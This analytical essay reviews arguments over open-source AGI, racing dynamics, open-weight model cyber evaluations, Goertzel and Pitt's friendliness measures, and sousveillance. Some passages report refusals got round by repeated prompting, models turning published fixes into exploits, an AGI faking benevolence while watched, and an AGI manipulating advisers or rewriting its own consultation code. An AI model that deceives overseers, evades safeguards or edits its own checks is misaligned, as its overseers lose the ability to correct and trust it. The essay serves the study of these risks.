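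Critics of a 2016 petition for transparent AI said that open source would teach bad or careless people to build dangerous systems. Hibbard (2016) replied in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would require large computing resources. If only governments and large companies can afford the hardware, a terrorist who downloads the code can do little with it.

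### Why Goertzel and Pitt distrusted closed projects

Goertzel and Pitt shared Hibbard's suspicion of small groups. They doubted self-appointed elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints", and preferred to draw on the intelligence of the whole world. They also appealed to Linus's law, a programmers' maxim named after the creator of Linux: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." If enough people read a program, each mistake will be obvious to somebody. In their experience, closed software teams find it very hard to get criticism of the same quality.

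Openness also lets outside theorists criticise the design itself. Someone who suspects that an AGI's goals are unstable can look at how the builders implemented them and identify the part that will fail. Without access to the design, critics can only discuss friendliness in general terms, and a sound theory doesn't help if the program doesn't follow it.

A secret project might not stay in safe hands. Someone could subvert its leaders, an outside power could seize it by force, or a member could defect for money, power or revenge after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt thought that history was full of such cases and that no group should be confident that it was immune. A theft from a secret project might be especially dangerous because outsiders would know little about what the thieves had.

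These are good reasons to distrust secrecy, but they don't show that publication is safer. Secrecy that sometimes fails can still keep most people from getting the technology. Goertzel and Pitt called their preference for openness intuitive, said they wouldn't argue for it rigorously, and acknowledged qualitative arguments on the other side. They thought neither approach was a panacea and that there were too many unknowns to compare the two precisely.

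The main risk Goertzel and Pitt saw was that terrorists would fork an open AGI, copying its code and developing it separately. They were somewhat reassured that, although there are many terrorist groups and anyone can find public information about many very dangerous technologies, these groups make little use of it. They suggested that few people who join such groups can turn published science into working systems. They admitted that they couldn't estimate how strong this effect was, or how safe the world already was.

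Goertzel and Pitt were relying on terrorists' lack of technical skill, which AGI might supply. A terrorist who finds a chemistry paper still needs a chemist, but an AGI can learn the chemistry itself. The comparison with existing technologies is therefore reassuring only for AI that is too weak to provide that skill.

### The argument for keeping AGI closed

The Singularity Institute's view of the danger was an argument for closed development. If an AGI without proven friendliness is likely to be fatal, publishing a working design lets people build one before anyone knows how to make it safe. Even if thousands of readers checked the design for flaws, one careless reader might run the program before the others found them. The Institute didn't always act on this reasoning, since it sponsored OpenCog.

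Publication is also irreversible, because a team can't get back the copies of code it has released. This favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous the code is, since the team can still release it later. Hibbard could reply that secrecy may be irreversible too, because nobody could demand the code from a group that had used a secret AGI to take over the world.

Competition gives builders another reason to hesitate. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. According to MIRI, Shulman contributed to the paper while a research fellow there.

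In the model, each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When *µ* is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

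Armstrong and his co-authors then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. They do this for three levels of information: no team knows anyone's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for a few sample values:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (*µ*) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
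|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. A team that knows nothing about its position gains too little from cutting corners to make it worthwhile when *µ* is high enough. If a team learns it is weak, it takes more risks to stay in contention. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader cuts its precautions when the second team is close behind. With enmity at 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. Complete ignorance is always safest, though public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and *µ* are both low.

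This result doesn't directly count against open source, because "information" in the model means knowledge of capabilities, not shared code. But shared code could affect the other quantities. It might let more teams compete, which raises the risk in the table from zero to 60 per cent if nobody knows any capability. It might also narrow the differences in capability between teams, which resembles a lower *µ*. On the other hand, Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies and discoveries as a way to reduce enmity, and halving enmity cuts the risk for five teams with no information from 60 to 20 per cent.

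The model can't show which effect would be larger. It also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, so it leaves out the main benefit Hibbard and Goertzel expected, which is that outsiders would find flaws without slowing the builders much.

### Which kinds of openness help

In his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom pointed out that a project can be open about some things and closed about others, for example by publishing its safety methods, goals and governance while withholding its source code. He assessed each kind of openness by its effect on two problems: making an AI do what its designers intend, and making sure that whoever controls it serves the common good.

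His main objection to publishing code and scientific results was that it would leave competitors closer together near the end of the race. Suppose a leading team finishes an AI and needs another six months to design and test its controls. If many rivals are almost level, the team may lose its lead by doing that work, and at least one rival will probably be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The leader would face the same problem if the controls made its AI a hundred times slower. A team with a long lead could tolerate either the delay or the slower AI for a while.

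Bostrom agreed with the builders that outsiders could improve safety. He argued that developers can easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe but get frequent, objective feedback about whether it works, so outside critics may correct more mistakes about safety than about performance. Outsiders may also care more about safety because they don't profit from the product.

He also partly supported Hibbard's fear of a small elite. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But if everyone has the same algorithms, those with the most computing power have an advantage, and they tend to be those who are already wealthy. If computing power is plentiful and the last obstacle is a single clever idea, openness could instead help a small group build AGI first.

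Bostrom concluded that openness about safety techniques was clearly good, openness about goals and governance was generally welcome, and openness about code might be harmful in the final stages. A project could publish its code early, when the information would spread anyway, and stop later. But rivals couldn't then treat its openness as a promise to share the benefits, because the project could stop publishing when those benefits became valuable. This is a problem for anyone who, like Hibbard, wants openness to prevent a monopoly.

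### How open weights differ from open source

Hibbard, Goertzel and Pitt were thinking of programs that people could read. Developers of today's leading AI systems write a program that trains a neural network on enormous amounts of data. This produces numbers, called weights, that determine how the network behaves. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, but its developer may keep the training data and code private or restrict what users may do. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI lists Google's Gemma 4 as having restricted open weights and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as unrestricted.

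Linus's law applies only partly to such models. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can point to the faulty line and correct it, but nobody can read a file of weights that way. Researchers can test how the model behaves, study its internal workings and train it further, and some of this work requires the weights. But finding that a model will help with cyberattacks doesn't show them which numbers to change. Even if the developer fixes the problem, people can keep using the old copies.

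Open weights also undermine Hibbard's argument about computing resources. Training a leading model is extremely expensive, so source code alone is of little use to a small group. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model for free and only has to run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the most capable systems within a year or less.

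*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes how releasing a model's weights weakens the developer's control. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor and ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model. It permanently loses those options when it releases the weights. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often reverse that training. When the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, a few repeat attempts got round the refusals.

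### Evidence from open-weight models

The best open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January on its general capabilities index. AISI found a gap of 4 to 7 months in cyber skills, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months using a newer open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the gap may not be shrinking steadily.

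The true gap could be larger. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for, and concluded that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Even so, the measured gap is about as long as the six-month delay in Bostrom's example. A leading company that paused for six months to work on safety might find that open models had nearly caught up by the end. But if the developers of those models learn partly by copying the leader, its pause would slow them too.

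The evidence on skill is less favorable to Goertzel and Pitt's argument. AISI tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months earlier. Neither model faced the active defenders that a well-protected company would have. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

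Epoch AI reported a more direct test in October 2026. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3, an AI model that anyone can download, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Goertzel and Pitt thought malicious groups were bad at turning public knowledge into a working system, but here the AI did much of that work. The case also complicates Linus's law, because attackers can learn from a published fix before users receive it.

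Open models still have limits. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly evaluated Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they used 41 weaknesses in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent, while the leading American models averaged about 76 per cent. K3 never managed to run code of its choice, the most serious result, while the best comparison models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

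These tests weaken Goertzel and Pitt's explanation without refuting their observation. Skilled researchers set up the tests, and a novice might not get the same results from the same model. Goertzel and Pitt were also describing how terrorists behave, and tests of a model's abilities don't measure that. But their reassurance depended on a shortage of technical skill, and open-weight models are making some of that skill easier to obtain.

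Defenders can use open models as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, running on that closed developer's models, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article thought this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics in a week the way ransomware gangs can.

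Outside scrutiny has produced useful information, but it doesn't depend on open release. The joint evaluation of K3 found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot released its weights under a custom licence, and AISI tests closed models too. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI as well as inspect it, but The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed models did not yet cover open ones.

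## Measures for raising the odds of a friendly AGI

Publishing an AGI's code may help outsiders find its flaws, but someone still has to give the machine decent values. Goertzel and Pitt devoted most of their 2012 paper to this problem and proposed nine measures:

1. Give the AGI the ability to acquire several kinds of ethical knowledge and combine them.
2. Teach it ethics through rich interaction, at a level that suits its stage of development.
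3. Give it stable goals arranged in a hierarchy.
4. Keep the early stages of recursive self-improvement fairly slow, with people closely involved.
5. Link the AGI tightly to the global brain.
6. Encourage deep discussion that builds consensus between people with very different views.
7. Create a community of AGIs that support one another.
8. Advance AGI software and the theory of AGI ethics together, at a measured pace.
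9. Develop advanced AGI sooner rather than later.

Measures 5 and 6 would draw on the knowledge and values of people online, and measure 7 relies on other AGIs to correct one that goes wrong.

Goertzel and Pitt wrote with open-source projects in mind, but most of their measures would suit any project. Without publishing any code, a closed company could start early, build an AGI with the right kinds of memory, give it stable goals, teach it in stages, slow its self-improvement, connect it to the internet and promote better debate online. Openness matters most for advancing ethical theory alongside the software, because outside theorists can't learn much from a system they never see. It would also help a community of AGIs from different builders, since the members are supposed to inspect one another's thinking.

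### Teaching an AGI ethics

People draw on several kinds of memory when they make moral judgements, and Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI to do the same. They matched six kinds of memory with six kinds of ethical knowledge and a way of communicating each:

| Memory | Ethical knowledge | How a teacher conveys it |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Judging a situation by similar ones in the past | Acting out scenes |
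| Sensorimotor | Feeling what others feel by mirroring their reactions | Creating images or sounds that reproduce an experience |
| Declarative | Reasoning about what is right | Explaining in words |
| Procedural | Habits of doing right, learned by imitation and reward | Demonstrating |
| Attentional | Noticing when ethics is at stake | Pointing things out |
| Intentional | Managing one's own goals, such as when ends justify means | Stating one's own goals |

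The lessons also have to come in the right order. An AGI that had not yet learned to share with its peers would not benefit from a lecture on justice. Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had earlier developed a theory of the stages of ethical development, from a mind that shows no consistent concern for others to one that has compassion for all sentient beings. An AGI has to combine empathy with reasoning about justice to get past childish ethics.

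Goertzel and Pitt's working example was a video game character controlled by OpenCog. Human players would teach it in a shared virtual world, rewarding or reproaching it and explaining why. The character could also watch how its teachers treated other people and AGIs, and question a teacher who broke his own rules. Much of this was still a plan. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel estimated in January 2012 that the OpenCog design was about half implemented, and he expected the finished system to resemble a childlike idiot savant that still needed an education.

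The character would start out seeking its teacher's approval, which is a weakness in the scheme. It would have a reason to look good while the teacher was watching, so the lessons could produce the fake benevolence the Institute feared.

### Goals that resist removal

Goertzel and Pitt wanted an AGI's goals to be more precise than a person's. People drop goals, pursue conflicting ones, and misjudge their own motives. Goertzel and Pitt thought it would be risky to give the same motivational system to something far more powerful than a person. Human empathy also has roots in bodily experience, such as a baby's contact with its parents, which a robot would lack even if its mind imitated a human one.

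In this design, the builders give the AGI one or more top goals. The system works out subgoals, perhaps with help from teachers or programmers, and spends a significant share of its activity pursuing these goals. Its other activity can be spontaneous, which is useful when no route to a goal is obvious. The AGI could still check whether a spontaneous act was likely to harm its goals.

Goertzel and Pitt suggested making an AGI's top goals stable by embedding each one in a network of related concepts. An AGI with the goal of keeping people safe, for example, would connect that goal with everything it knows about injury, fear, shelter and rescue. If a faulty rewrite deleted the goal, those concepts might still lead the AGI to behave in much the same way. They cautioned that this could depend heavily on the AGI's architecture.

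The same resilience might make a bad idea of safety in the network as hard for the builders to remove as a good one. The network also shapes what the goal means, and Goertzel and Pitt wanted one of an AGI's top goals to be understanding the others better. A goal could therefore stay at the top for years while its meaning changed.

The design is close to one Goertzel had criticised. In 2002 he predicted that a self-modifying AI would soon overturn Yudkowsky's hierarchy, in which every goal derives from being good to humans. Goertzel's own hierarchy is looser, because it allows several top goals and some activity that serves none of them. This doesn't obviously make it more stable.

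In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel said a superintelligence would be unlikely to remain obsessed with a stupid goal, such as reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He suggested that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so real intelligent systems would run partly on implicit processes and might drift away from certain goals. But he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and without one it is hard to see why friendliness would survive the drift.

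The goals of the game character were much more modest. They came from the Psi theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which treats motivation as a set of demands to satisfy. The character had demands for energy, which it needed to keep functioning; for certainty about its world, which encouraged it to explore; and for affiliation, the company and attention of others. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that even the social demands were "not currently chosen specifically to promote friendliness". They were using simple goals to study how demands interact, and said that the demand for energy would need to be tempered by demands that encouraged responsible behaviour.

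A character that must keep up its energy already has a reason to protect its supply. Omohundro had warned that AIs would develop such drives without anyone programming them, but this character's programmers gave it one deliberately. The drive is harmless in a video game. However, experiments with this character couldn't show whether friendly goals stay friendly, because it had no friendly goals.

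### Self-improvement with company

An AGI with good goals might still lose them when it rewrote itself. To guard against this, Goertzel and Pitt proposed giving it a strong built-in motivation to consult people and other AGIs about its modifications rather than modify itself alone. This would probably slow the AGI down, and it would give others a chance to notice if something was going wrong. They pointed out that this is almost the opposite of AI boxing, the proposal to confine an AGI to a tightly controlled environment with little outside contact.

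Consultation helps only if the advisers understand the changes. People could probably follow the first few improvements, which are the ones this measure covers, but they would have less to contribute as the AGI surpassed their understanding. An AGI in constant contact with people also has more chances to manipulate them than a boxed one. The consulting AGI could also rewrite the code that makes it consult anyone, so the measure works only if its goals are already stable.

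Competition makes this harder, because a team that skips consultation can move faster. Goertzel and Pitt didn't claim to know how fast such a team could move, because nobody had experimented with recursive self-improvement. They thought it might run into unknown bottlenecks or accelerate in unforeseen ways.

### Whether better odds are enough

These measures could all help and still leave a large chance of disaster. Yudkowsky demands more because he thinks human values are fragile. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he imagined a mind with almost all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It might replay one excellent experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend without caring whether it had done either. Yudkowsky thought that both minds would create almost worthless futures despite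 having most human values. He compared the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine digits out of ten right doesn't connect you to somebody who is 90 per cent like the person you wanted.

He didn't expect a machine without boredom to notice the missing value and add it, because it would have no reason to think anything was wrong. Humans evolved a desire for novelty for its own sake, but most goal-seeking machines would explore only as much as was efficient and then keep using the best option they had found.

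If Yudkowsky is right, an AGI with values close to human ones may still be far from safe. A measure that raised the chance of getting every essential value right from 10 to 20 per cent would be extremely valuable, but one that only brought the AGI's values closer to ours, while still getting some essential ones wrong, might achieve nothing. Goertzel and Pitt don't distinguish between these effects, and it is unclear which of them an ethical education would have.

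In the dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel answered that the Institute was worrying about the wrong kind of machine. He recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University in which Anna Salamon said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said a random mind was unlikely to be friendly. Goertzel replied that nobody was proposing to build one. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like design and friendly-looking goals, make it more inclined than people are to act on its goals, raise it with care and integrate it into society. By his account, Salamon then retreated to the claim that any risk of destroying humanity called for great caution.

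Muehlhauser conceded part of Goertzel's complaint in their published exchange. He acknowledged that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least to his satisfaction.

Goertzel's reply works against the argument about random minds, but it doesn't deal with Yudkowsky's example of a mind that someone got almost right, except that it lacks boredom. Goertzel had discussed the fragility of values more directly in his 2010 post on the Scary Idea. He called human values fuzzy and always shifting, and he thought an AGI would learn them best by interacting with people, since people know them largely through habit, empathy and experience. But the historical changes that made values look robust to him all took place in human brains, which never lost the capacity for boredom, so they are much weaker evidence about a machine that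 might never have had it.

The LessWrong post *On the fragility of values* argues that a complete set of human values is fairly robust, and that the fragile step is defining it. It considers a machine that maximises the sum of a full statement of human values and some unrelated goal. Such a machine could still create a good world, provided that the unrelated goal can only slightly reduce how well human values are fulfilled. A commenter objected that a value missing from the definition might be satisfied anyway, since the modern world produces plenty of carbon dioxide without trying to. That is possible, but it leaves the missing value to luck. Goertzel and Pitt try to handle the fragile step with ethical lessons, but have no test for whether a value is missing.

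The Institute's alternative didn't offer certainty either. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) gives the example of Michael Rabin's 1979 proof that an attacker could break an encryption system only if they could factor a certain large number. The proof is valuable because factoring large numbers is hard, but it doesn't stop anyone from stealing the key. Both camps were therefore trying to improve the odds, but they disagreed about how much a proof would help and whether anyone could find one.

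Goertzel sketched a design called GOLEM, which he thought might lead to provably safe AGI because it could keep its original goals as it modified itself. He claimed it was closer to a provably friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public. But it would need far too much computing power to be practical, and he suspected that any highly intelligent system on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable.

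Researchers still disagree about proofs of AI safety. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that they shouldn't resign themselves to treating AGIs as black boxes. They could study a network's inner workings, translate what they find into formal terms and reason about the result. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023), written for the British research agency ARIA, suggests combining mathematical proofs with scientific models of the world. If anyone can make the models accurate enough, this might meet Goertzel and Pitt's objection that a proof would need a formal description of the AI's surroundings. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is more sceptical, because people who predict how real-world systems will behave treat their predictions as estimates. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine will produce a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is much less useful than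 a guarantee that it never will.

Goertzel and Pitt said that nobody could quantify how much their nine measures would help, so a project could follow all of them and still not know whether a friendly AGI had become more likely than not. Even if it had, there could still be, say, a 30 per cent chance of an unfriendly one.

Goertzel argued in his defence that people also die because of delay, since an AGI could cure diseases. In the post that IEET carried, he joked that people who avoided creating beneficial AGI were killing his grandmother. His argument is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but it does little to justify accepting a large risk to everyone if a few more years of work could reduce it.

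### Starting sooner to go more slowly

Learning ethics from early AGIs, as Goertzel proposed in 2010, works only if progress is slow enough for researchers to revise their theories and designs at each stage. A world government could enforce such a pace, but Goertzel and Pitt thought history showed the downsides of that much power. An AI Nanny could enforce it too, but someone would first have to build one. Goertzel and Pitt's remaining suggestion was to start serious work on AGI as soon as possible.

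They admit that this is somewhat ironic, but argue that computers, programming languages and algorithms keep improving, so the same idea for an AGI will take longer to develop now than in ten years. Researchers who begin with poor tools have to go slowly, which lets the theorists keep up. If serious work begins only when the tools are excellent, people with little interest in ethics may rush through all of it.

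A simple calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose an AGI takes 20 units of work to build, researchers can do one unit a year with today's tools, and better tools steadily double their speed every two years. If they start now, they finish in about six years. If they wait ten years, they begin 32 times as fast and finish in about seven months. The early start gives theorists about six years to study increasingly capable systems, but AGI arrives after about six years instead of ten and a half.

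Whether that is a good trade depends on how people learn to make AGI safe. If they need working systems, as Goertzel believed, they would learn little during ten years of waiting. The late start gives them four and a half more years if they can make progress through theory. The Singularity Institute put more faith in theory. In a paper Goertzel quoted in the dialogue, Muehlhauser and Salamon had written that people working on AI safety theory would very much appreciate extra time.

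The following year, MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) described the main problem as not knowing how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. MIRI therefore prioritized research on that problem over trying to stop bad actors. This supports the advice to let safety research outpace capability research, so that people know how to control an AGI before anyone can build one. That advice conflicts with Goertzel's plan when the same work advances both kinds of research. Every improvement to OpenCog would give his theorists something to study, but would also bring AGI closer.

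An early start also reduces the risk of a hardware overhang, a stock of spare computers. The Institute had warned that the first AGI could use such a stock to run many fast copies of itself. But starting early helps only if people can develop the necessary ideas on weak hardware and if hardware improves independently of AI. The second condition may fail, because promising AI can attract money for more and better chips. And if the early work is open source, a reckless team that arrives later can combine it with better tools.

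Events since 2012 have not followed the plan. OpenCog started early, but large neural networks overtook it, and probably no one could have developed those networks on the computers Goertzel and Pitt had. By 2025, MIRI was unwilling in its statement *The Problem* to rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two. Yet Dalrymple had written in 2023 that there was no known technical way to ensure that powerful AI systems interact with the real world as intended. This is close to what Goertzel and Pitt feared, that development would outpace the theory meant to guide it.

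The field as a whole never followed the advice to start early, so these events don't refute it. They do suggest that one small project can't slow everyone else down by starting first. Early work on theory didn't solve the problem, and Yudkowsky came to regard his earlier research on it as a failure. Goertzel and Pitt were right that more exciting AI would attract more resources for safety. ARIA, for example, made the mathematics of safe AI one of its original research areas. Researchers now have many capable systems to study, as Goertzel wanted, but competition between companies leaves them little control over how fast the next ones arrive.

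### Reception and Cox's extension

Readers on LessWrong gave the paper a mixed reception. The poster who started the thread *[link] Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* found its case against regulation fairly convincing, but didn't expect the nine measures to work in a hard takeoff or if there was a serious hardware overhang. The poster thought they might still work if a hard takeoff was possible but didn't come immediately after the first AGIs. One commenter called the section on starting sooner "a little shaky" and noted that Goertzel would benefit if people followed its advice. His interest is a reason to examine the argument closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

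Another commenter wanted to protect an AGI's goals by storing them in a shared ledger like Bitcoin's. Nobody could change the top goal of being friendly, and people would need reputation points to adjust the goals below it. This might prevent tampering, but someone would still have to define "friendly".

Cox (2015), in *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation*, considered what kind of ethics an AGI should learn. He thought conventional ethics courses were a poor model because they teach students to work alone, applying a principle to a dilemma. In one Harvard class, students imagine a doctor with four patients who each need a different organ and a healthy fifth patient who could supply them all. One student suggested using the organs of one of the dying patients to save the other three. The lecturer, Michael Sandel, said this was interesting but spoiled the philosophical point.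 Cox thought teachers should encourage the student's kind of thinking.

Cox therefore wanted AGIs to learn negotiation. Skilled negotiators look for the interests behind people's demands and invent options that benefit everyone, and Cox believed a machine could learn this too. He also proposed replacing the Golden Rule with a "Rainbow Rule": treat others as they would like you to treat them. An AGI that followed it would ask people what they wanted instead of assuming they were like itself.

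Asking people what they want is a sensible habit for a machine that differs greatly from them. But people often want incompatible things, and some want to hurt others, so the AGI would need further rules to decide whose wishes counted. Negotiation also works best when each side needs the other's consent. Cox recognised this and cited Thucydides' account of Melos, a weakly defended island. The Athenians demanded its surrender and offered no moral justification, arguing only that the strong take what they can. A superhuman AGI could have a similar advantage in a negotiation with humanity.

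## Transparency and sousveillance

Goertzel and Pitt's nine measures help only if a project adopts them. If a company or government ignored them, someone outside would have to notice and intervene. Goertzel and Hibbard hoped that the public could do this if it could see what AGI builders were doing. They borrowed the idea from an older argument about cameras, police and privacy.

### Watching from above and from below

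"Surveillance" comes from the French for watching from above. Mann (2012), a Canadian engineer known for his wearable cameras, describes it as those on top watching those underneath. He uses "sousveillance", from the French for "under", for the reverse, in which ordinary people observe and record those in power. For example, a customer who films a shop's security guard is practising sousveillance.

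Mann (2016), in *Surveillance (oversight), Sousveillance (undersight), and Metaveillance (seeing sight itself)*, notes that surveillance cameras are usually fixed in place and often capture only part of the truth. Small wireless cameras let people record events from where they stand. Bollier, in *Sousveillance as a Response to Surveillance*, quotes the argument, from a passage on this work, that any society with surveillance needs sousveillance to stay healthy, fair and balanced.

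In his 1998 book *The Transparent Society*, the American physicist and science fiction writer David Brin made a broader proposal, "reciprocal accountability", in which everyone can see what others do and challenge it. He feared that people would respond to the spread of cameras and databases by demanding secrecy. According to the P2P Foundation's summary of the book, he thought governments, criminals and the wealthy would keep watching everyone else anyway, and the public would lose its means of watching them. Arnold Kling, who reread the book for Econlib in 2013, took its main lesson to be that liberty depends on an accountable state rather than a weak one.

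Mann's argument requires only that the public can watch the powerful. Brin would also let people watch one another, which sounds like the end of privacy. He answers this objection in *In Defense of a Transparent Society* with the example of a restaurant. Diners who can see the whole room will catch anyone who leans over to eavesdrop, and most people consider eavesdropping worse than whatever the eavesdropper might overhear. If the owner put paper screens between the tables, snoops could listen through them unseen.

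### How the idea reached AGI

Goertzel discussed sousveillance before he connected it with AGI, in the Cosmist Manifesto's *Happy Goldfish Bowl to You, to Me, to Everyone* (2009), which starts from an Isaac Asimov story about a machine that lets anyone spy on anyone. He used "sousveillance" to mean "all seeing all", which is closer to Brin's idea than to Mann's. He preferred this to a world where only a chosen few could watch. But he worried that exposure would push people to conform, and he thought it too early to say whether the result would be good or bad.

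Goertzel put some of these doubts to Brin in a 2011 interview for *H+ Magazine*, excerpted in Futurismic's *David Brin talks sousveillance* (2011). Brin hoped that people would look hard at anyone who seemed to be cheating or plotting and leave everyone else alone, because they would want allies when somebody intruded on them. Goertzel thought this was only one possible outcome, and that endless spying might become the culture or companies might force employees to watch one another. He remained interested in sousveillance, and in *You will be watched* (2014), Brin recommended a later article by Goertzel about its use in exposing abuses of power.

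In March 2016, Goertzel, Hibbard and three others joined the Ethiopian firm iCog Labs in launching a petition for AI transparency. The accompanying article, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, called for openness about what AI is used for and how it works. Some of its reasons repeat the case for open source, but others concern what the public could do with the information. If a company's AI slipped political persuasion into ordinary conversation, people who knew about it could resist. If they knew about military uses, they could press for treaties like those against chemical and biological weapons. If they knew that a group losing the race to build AI was taking risks to catch up, they could act to stop it.

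Hibbard feared manipulation most. He thought an AI able to hold a natural conversation could eventually control society through subtle persuasion and peer pressure, and that this was a small step from existing advertising. Transparency seems useful against this danger because hidden persuasion works less well when people know about it. It is less obvious how transparency would help against an AGI that could do harm before anyone had time to object.

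### The steps from seeing to stopping

Five days after the petition appeared, Hibbard explained how he expected people to deal with secret and dangerous AI projects. Outsiders would detect them, and governments would stop them because public opinion demanded it. This requires four things to happen:

1. Somebody sees the project.
2. They recognise that it is dangerous.
3. They tell others, who believe them.
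4. Those others are willing and able to stop it in time.

The plan fails if any step fails. If each step independently had a 70 per cent chance of success, the whole plan would work about 24 per cent of the time. More watchers raise the chance that somebody will notice and understand the danger, but they can't stop a project that has become too powerful.

### Seeing the project

Hibbard thought a secret AGI would be hard to hide, because it would use so much computing power and have to interact with the world to learn. He developed the second point in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency* (2017), a response to a set of guidelines for AI research. He argued that malicious builders might get good algorithms but would still need data about the world, and that gathering it would expose them. He also expected AI to be good at detecting secret AIs.

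Goertzel and Pitt had reached almost the opposite conclusion in 2012. They argued that a ban would fail because, after an AGI Sputnik moment, "monitoring AGI development would be next to impossible". They didn't discuss what this meant for transparency, but if intelligence agencies can't monitor AGI development, it is hard to see how private citizens could. Goertzel signed the petition four years later without explaining what had changed.

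So far Hibbard has been closer to the truth about the biggest projects. Companies train the leading AI systems in enormous data centres, which they can't easily hide from neighbours or electricity suppliers. But someone who finds one learns little about the software inside, because the same chips could be running a chatbot or an AGI that is redesigning itself. Hibbard's argument also applies mainly to training, since running a copy of a finished system takes much less equipment.

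Employees can see much more than outsiders, and an employee who documents management's actions is practising sousveillance in Mann's original sense. Hibbard wanted public disapproval to be so strong that the best developers would refuse to work on secret projects. He was encouraged by Google DeepMind, which was publishing some of its code in 2016. Public disapproval has not been strong enough to stop Google from now keeping its leading Gemini models closed.

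Governments might detect AGI development better with help from machines. Carl Shulman has suggested using narrow AI to search surveillance data for signs of it. AI inspectors could also examine secret sites and report only treaty violations, which would protect a country's other secrets. Each country would have to trust that the inspectors reported nothing else, so the countries would need a way to examine the inspectors' code together. This would be surveillance rather than sousveillance, since governments would be doing the watching.

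### Understanding what one sees

Goertzel had identified a more basic difficulty in 2009. If everyone could see into everyone else's mind, he wrote in the Cosmist Manifesto, "not just intelligence but incomprehensible intelligence will be at a premium." People who couldn't hide their thoughts would gain an advantage from thoughts that nobody else could follow. He was writing about people, but an AGI would have this advantage automatically. Even if its builders published everything it did, outsiders might not recognize what it was planning.

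Hibbard's favourite example, the Volkswagen emissions scandal, makes transparency look easier than it would be for AI. Volkswagen lied about what its cars' software did to control emissions, and trade secrecy helped to conceal this. Hibbard wanted people to react to secret AI projects the way the owners of those cars had reacted. But researchers exposed Volkswagen by measuring the cars' exhaust emissions on the road, and the law already set a limit on them. Nobody has a comparable instrument for detecting dangerous intentions, or an agreed limit on how generally intelligent a system may be.

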